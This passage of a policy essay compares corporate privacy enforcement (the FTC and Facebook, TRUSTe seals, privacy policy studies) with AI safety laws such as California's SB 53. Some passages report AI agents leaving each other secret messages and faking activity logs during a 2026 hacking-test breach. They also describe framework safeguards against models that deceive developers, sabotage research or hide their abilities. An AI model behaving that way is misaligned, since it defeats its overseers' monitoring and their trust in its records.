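The 2012 order required assessments by a "qualified, objective, independent" professional, and Facebook used the accounting firm PwC. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. In December 2015, during that period, Facebook executives learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated user data. CBS News noted that the heavily redacted report didn't make clear whether Facebook had told PwC. The breach affected 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a copy of the assessment.

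MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reported that PwC based its opinion on the privacy program "set forth in Management's Assertion", which means it compared Facebook's controls with Facebook's own description of its program. An assessor using this method can easily miss a problem that the company leaves out of the description. Emails that EPIC later obtained show that FTC staff had doubts about the 2015 and 2017 assessments because the assessments didn't show how Facebook had dealt with the privacy effects of acquiring other companies. The FTC did not announce that it was reopening its investigation until March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica breach became public.

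The 2019 settlement was meant to fix this. It let the government approve the assessor, created a privacy committee on Facebook's board, and required the chief executive to certify compliance every year. Facebook also had to report any incident in which an outsider violated its policies by accessing the data of 500 or more users.

The next assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, was more critical. In July 2021 it found "gaps and weaknesses" in the program and said it needed substantial additional work, according to FTC allegations reported by Insurance Journal (2023). Government approval of the assessor may have made a difference, even though Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that year, had still hired Protiviti itself. But Protiviti was also judging a newer and more demanding program. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) denies any violation and points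 out that the assessment covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement.

In May 2023 the FTC proposed much stronger terms that would bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program complied with the order and had no material gaps, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. This would work like a pause commitment, except that someone outside the company would decide whether the conditions for release were met. Meta sued to stop the FTC from reopening the order. Almost three years later the two sides were still in court, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

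The orders probably did change Meta's behavior. A spokesperson told The Record that the company had invested more than $5.5 billion in its privacy program since 2019, which is more than the penalty. That figure is Meta's own, and European law would have required some of the work anyway. Still, it is hard to find an AI safety framework that has led to spending on this scale, and Meta's spending followed a large penalty for breaking an earlier promise.

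### Privacy policies grew longer and vaguer

Companies might write more carefully if they can get into trouble for what they promise. Amos and colleagues collected more than a million privacy policies from over 130,000 websites and found that the median policy grew 74 percent, from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. It also became harder to read, going from about a US grade 12 reading level in 2000 to above grade 13 in 2019. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) similarly found that policies became less readable over 25 years, particularly around the introduction of new privacy laws.

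The phrase "may collect" was among those that spread the most. The share of policies containing it rose by 22 percentage points from its lowest level to its highest. A company that writes "we may collect your location" is telling the truth whether or not it collects it, and it can start later without changing the text. Amos and colleagues suggest that policies may be becoming more ambiguous, though they call for further research. AI companies use "may" in a similar way in their frameworks.

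The longer policies still left out a lot. Another team had found web beacons, tiny invisible images that help track visitors, on 94.6 percent of the 10,000 most popular websites. Only 25.8 percent of the policies that Amos and colleagues examined for 2019 mentioned them. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap somewhat, since the Amos sample also included less popular sites, which may use fewer beacons. The policies came much closer to matching what sites did with cookies, a tracking technology most people have heard of.

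The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, specifies what companies must disclose, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) compared the policies of thousands of websites before and after the law took effect. They used software to measure how specifically each policy described matters such as what data the company collects and why it shares that data.

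| | Popular sites in EU countries | Popular sites worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before | 1,936 words | 1,709 words |
| Average length after | 2,621 words | 2,140 words |
| Became more specific | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Became less specific | 22.7% | 17.8% |

The policies became much longer but only slightly more specific on balance. Some companies replaced general descriptions with exact ones, but others added new topics in general terms. One new clause, for example, covered sharing "personal information" in a reorganization without naming the type of information. More than 58 percent of the policies that improved their coverage of data retention were still not fully specific about it.

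After the GDPR, companies covered more of the required subjects, including how long they keep data and how users can see it. But no group of websites was clearly free of the law's influence, so the study can't separate its effect from other trends. The study does show that a policy's length is a poor guide to how specific it is, even when companies face large fines.

### What apps do without saying so

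A policy can also be incomplete because its writers don't know what the product does. Zimmeck, Story and colleagues (2019) built MAPS, a system that compares the code of Android apps with their privacy policies, and ran it on 1,035,853 free apps. MAPS recorded a potential compliance issue whenever an app seemed to collect or share a type of data that its policy didn't disclose, even in general terms.

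The average app had 2.89 potential issues. There was no link to a privacy policy for 49.1 percent of apps, although 88.6 percent performed at least one of the practices the researchers looked for. About 15 percent of apps used location data, and roughly four in five of those had at least one potential issue involving location.

Most of these issues are omissions, so they don't show that companies often break explicit promises. Policies so rarely stated that an app would *not* do something that the researchers had to write artificial examples to train their software. The software also made mistakes. In a check against 100 apps, it averaged 71 percent at detecting potential issues, on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases.

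A privacy policy can still be deceptive if it lists examples of the data collected but omits the item users would care about most. The social networking app Path told users that it collected "certain information", such as their internet address and browser type. It allegedly also collected their contacts, and the FTC considered the policy incomplete.

Potential issues were more common for data sent to third parties, such as advertising networks. Developers often add ready-made code from these companies and may not know everything it collects. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. More detailed policies would help only if the people writing them also found out what the code did.

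Newer apps were more likely to have a privacy policy, but they also had more potential issues because they collected more kinds of data. Their developers disclosed a larger share of what the apps did, but not enough to offset the additional collection. A company can therefore improve its documents while leaving a growing number of practices undisclosed.

### Who pays for a seal of approval

One way to close such gaps is to have an outsider certify that a company follows its policy. TRUSTe, founded as a nonprofit, sold a privacy seal that thousands of websites displayed. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4 percent of TRUSTe's sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the other popular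 sites in the sample.

Privacy seals were subject to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people it suits least. An honest site with a good reputation gains little from a seal, while a dubious site gains a lot if it can get one without much scrutiny. The problem was worse because, as Edelman (2006) pointed out, certifiers received a fee for every site they certified and nothing for turning one away.

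TRUSTe (2006) rejected these conclusions, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site that succeeded had to change its policies, practices or website first. That could be true even if Edelman was right, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than average. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program also had worse records than comparable companies when the program began. A stronger objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, which the safety ratings Edelman used didn't exactly measure. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman.

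TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified site annually, but the FTC alleged in 2014 that it had skipped this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The case didn't depend on whether the sites were trustworthy. TRUSTe had also let sites describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It paid $200,000, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014), or less than $200 for each skipped check. The FTC (2015) approved a final order the following March that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

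TRUSTe's promise of an annual check was specific enough for the FTC to count the breaches, but they had gone on for about seven years. Website visitors could not tell whether the check had taken place, and the sites that paid for the seal had little reason to complain if it had not. Reviewers hired by the AI company they review have a similar incentive to be lax. The company could weaken that incentive by letting someone else choose the reviewers, or by paying into a common fund that assigns them.

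### When broad duties produce good practice

Research on corporate privacy also offers an argument against relying on detailed rules. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers about how their companies managed privacy. They largely agreed with critics that US privacy law, as written, was weak, incomplete and confusing, but found that leading companies often did more than it required. An active FTC with a broad mandate gave companies reason to worry about what it would object to next, and privacy officers could use that uncertainty to gain influence over decisions.

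Their later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, compared companies in the United States and Europe. According to the publisher's summary (Penguin, 2024), privacy practices were strongest in the United States and Germany, where regulation was more ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended to build compliance processes instead of making privacy part of their everyday decisions.

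These findings fit the lease experiments, in which a less precise standard made finance executives more cautious. A company that must act "reasonably" has to keep asking what the regulator would accept, rather than stopping at the end of a checklist, and it needs someone with enough authority to act on the answer.

However, the US interviews were with privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. Privacy officers may also overestimate how much their policies affect engineers' work. And the few countries compared differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the results to the wording of their laws.

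Facebook is a counterexample. An order from the same regulator gave it a broad duty to run a reasonable privacy program, but it allegedly let revenue influence how it enforced its own rules. Nearly all of its revenue came from advertising that relied on user data, so protecting privacy conflicted with its main business. Many of the companies that Bamberger and Mulligan studied may have had less to lose by protecting privacy. An AI company that has to delay its best model is probably closer to Facebook's position.

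Broad duties also depend heavily on who runs the regulator. In September 2025 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that privacy offers no easy answers, "only trade-offs" (AdExchanger, *FTC Consumer Protection Chief*, 2025). An official who thinks this way may read "reasonable" more leniently than a predecessor did, even if the law stays the same. A promise to delete data within 30 days would mean the same thing under both officials, although either could decide not to enforce it.

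## Laws that hold companies to their own safety documents

Deception law is poorly suited to enforcing safety frameworks because few people read one before choosing a chatbot. A newer kind of law avoids this problem by making a company liable for failing to follow its own framework, though the company still decides most of what the framework promises. California passed the first such law in the United States, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

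### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the level of protection. The state can seek a fine if a company breaks a promise to pause, but not for failing to pause if the company's framework never mentions it.

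| Duty | Limit |
|---|---|
| Follow the framework | The company writes it |
| Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Nobody has to approve the change, and it can weaken the framework |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or compliance | Exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith |
| Summarize risk assessments and their results when releasing a model | The company may redact trade secrets and security details |
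| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | The public can't see them |

The fine depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $20 billion a year in early 2026, and a company at that rate takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

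In the earlier break-even example, an early release was worth $100 million. To make the company wait, the state would have to be certain of proving more than 100 violations at the maximum fine. That is possible, because the law doesn't explain how to count violations, and the FTC counted page views in Facebook's case. An official finding could also drive away customers and staff.

The state also has to discover the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report violations only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A product engineer who notices that a promised test was never run might have to rely on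 California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. IAPP's *The new frontier* says her approval depended on an amendment she had negotiated with the legislature. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, describe the remaining differences between the act and California's SB 53 as minor but meaningful. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

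Most of those differences make New York's law stricter. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It also lets regulators write implementing rules, which might be able to demand more detail in frameworks, whereas California's legislature would have to amend its law to require that.

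The European Union's AI Act relies on a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the act's requirements for the most capable models. METR (2025) wrote an example framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with sections on how a company identifies and analyzes risks and decides whether to accept them. According to a California State Senate press release, companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. The agency may notice problems that outsiders would miss, but journalists and watchdogs can't help check the plans because they can't see them.

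Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these requirements up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment that clarified the enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office took effect six days earlier, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

The next table applies the break-even model to a company with $10 billion in revenue. As before, outsiders have a 20 percent chance of proving that the company broke a vague promise and an 80 percent chance for a detailed one.

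| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Expected fine, vague promise | Expected fine, detailed promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| European Union | $300 million | $60 million | $240 million |

If releasing early is worth $100 million, only the European fine is large enough for the wording to change the company's decision. The comparison is rough because regulators may fine a company much less than the maximum. The Commission would also be punishing the company for breaching the AI Act, which isn't quite the same as breaching its own framework.

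### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute about compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. But the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule out the possibility and applied High safeguards as a precaution.

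OpenAI's framework has one set of safeguards against people who misuse a High model and another against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. On February 10, Nolan reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the second set.

OpenAI replied that it needed the second set only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it released with the model.

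| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards against misbehavior | A High cybersecurity rating | A High cybersecurity rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| What settles whether they apply | The rating, which OpenAI had announced | OpenAI's judgment of the model's autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI broke its framework | The safeguards weren't required |

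OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can hack but can't act alone for long has fewer opportunities to evade its developers. But several outside critics, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, found the original text unambiguous. According to the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI acknowledged in the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

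OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It applied the hacking safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model was High. For autonomy, it relied on the model's failure to show the ability in proxy tests, though it conceded that it had no definitive test. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have had to apply the second set of safeguards even on its own reading. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In its system card, OpenAI credits GPT-5.3-Codex with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons", though that may fall short of what the company means by long-range autonomy.

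A court would have to choose between the readings before it could decide whether OpenAI broke its framework. SB 53's good-faith exemption wouldn't settle the matter, because it covers only what a company says. OpenAI could therefore be liable if the Midas Project's reading is correct, even if it reasonably believed it was complying. Clearer wording would have prevented this dispute. The framework described in detail what the safeguards had to protect against, but that detail was of little use while people disagreed about whether the safeguards applied.

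If the clarification narrowed the rule, it may have been a material change, which would require OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification, neither of which was required if it only explained the rule. In September, OpenAI still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework, so it apparently considered the clarification an explanation.

No official ruling on the dispute seems to have followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

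### A separate document for the law

Once promises carry penalties, companies have a reason to promise less, as Downs and colleagues' theory predicts. A $1 million fine could lead companies to weaken their safety documents without changing their behavior, because rewording a sentence takes little effort and the fine is too small to make a company delay a valuable model.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document to satisfy the law. The Midas Project's article describes it as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with defined risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but it left its more detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treats as voluntary.

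California might still be able to enforce some of those promises. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that the state could argue the Responsible Scaling Policy also counts as one, although Anthropic's choice of a different document as its framework makes this harder. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a company says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the good-faith exemption applies to that ban and not to the duty to follow the framework.

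A company that often revises its policy may reasonably want to avoid legal liability for every experimental clause. If Anthropic had used one document as both its policy and its compliance framework, it might have removed the detailed promises. But with separate documents, its most specific promises are probably the hardest to enforce, and an auditor who checked only the compliance framework would learn little about them.

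Zhu couldn't find three early versions of Anthropic's compliance framework. The state could presumably demand them, but outsiders also need them to tell whether Anthropic followed the rules in force at the time.

SB 53 probably didn't cause Anthropic to drop its pause pledge in February 2026. Karnofsky began pushing for that rewrite seven months before California's governor signed the law, and the separate document had already reduced the legal risk of keeping the pledge.

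It is also unclear whether liability influenced xAI's June 2026 revision. The revision weakened half of xAI's commitments, which could reflect a fear of fines, but xAI had weakened nearly as large a share in August 2025, before the law existed. The duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have made revisions more transparent, since Zhu found no published account of xAI's revision and no improvement at other companies.

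### Whether a legal minimum can limit the retreat

A law that specifies what every framework must contain can limit how far companies retreat. SB 53 partly does this, because the attorney general can seek a fine if a framework omits one of the ten required subjects. Lawfare argues that the law formalizes what a few developers already did and compels transparency from those that hadn't followed the best safety practices. The law may therefore improve the weakest frameworks even if it encourages companies with stronger ones to promise less.

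How much the minimum achieves depends on what counts as describing an approach. These invented clauses show how much room the law may leave.

| Subject | A clause that might satisfy SB 53 | A clause that outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "We use expert judgment to identify dangerous capabilities." | "A model that completes any of these five attacks crosses the threshold." |
| Outside assessment | "We consult third parties where appropriate." | "An outside laboratory tests every new model before release." |
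| Internal governance | "Senior leaders review important decisions." | "The safety officer must approve each release in writing." |

California hasn't settled how much detail it will expect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists this among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. It supports letting companies design their own practices while government bodies verify the results. Some of its contributors have since moved to OpenAI, Anthropic or the California office that receives incident reports.

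Dean Ball, who advised on the report and now works at OpenAI, has said that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Their case resembles Kaplow's argument for standards over rules when circumstances change quickly.

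In its article, the Midas Project accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that this doesn't mean companies should. It points to financial accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. An AI equivalent could update its requirements without waiting for a new law. But it would need experts who don't depend on the companies, and the careers of Ball and the other contributors show that such experts may be hard to keep.

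In 2026 Illinois passed the first US law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. Auditors would make breaches easier to detect, but they would have little to check if a company's framework promises very little.

### OpenAI's request for stronger rules

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents. In August a state official told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED explained that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

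The law is less clear than that, because its definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior. During the breach, which happened in a test of hacking rather than deception, OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This arguably met the definition. Again, whether a detailed rule applied depended on how officials read one clause, this time in the law.

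On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

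OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, said that the new requirements could burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI's lead, but might still be necessary. OpenAI was already paying for much of this monitoring, so a legal duty would add more to its rivals' costs than to its own. That makes the request self-serving, but the duty would also reduce the competitive disadvantage that companies cite when they drop a costly promise.

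Because the proposal would regulate conduct directly, a company couldn't avoid the monitoring by leaving it out of its framework, as it can with many safeguards now. OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still wrote that the state would need to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

### The first eleven months

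Enforcement has concentrated on the Hugging Face breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

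California filed a lawsuit less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But a claim that a company misled the public can rest on ordinary consumer protection law as well as on SB 53, so the case may not show how well the state can enforce a framework. The case would be a better test if the court had to decide whether OpenAI followed its own rules. In July, critics told Fortune that a plain reading of the framework put the models behind the breach at the Critical level, which requires safeguards before development continues (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026).

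It is too early to tell whether the law has made companies keep more of their promises. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." No company has been publicly penalized for breaking its framework, which could mean that companies are following their frameworks, that nobody has detected the violations, or that investigators are still working. Researchers also can't easily compare companies covered by the law with similar ones that aren't, because it covers the largest developers. Those companies also faced security breaches and demands from other governments in 2026, which could have changed their conduct without SB 53.

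From January 1, 2027, California must publish annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, which will provide more evidence. The law requires the state to combine and anonymize the information, so readers still won't learn which companies were involved.
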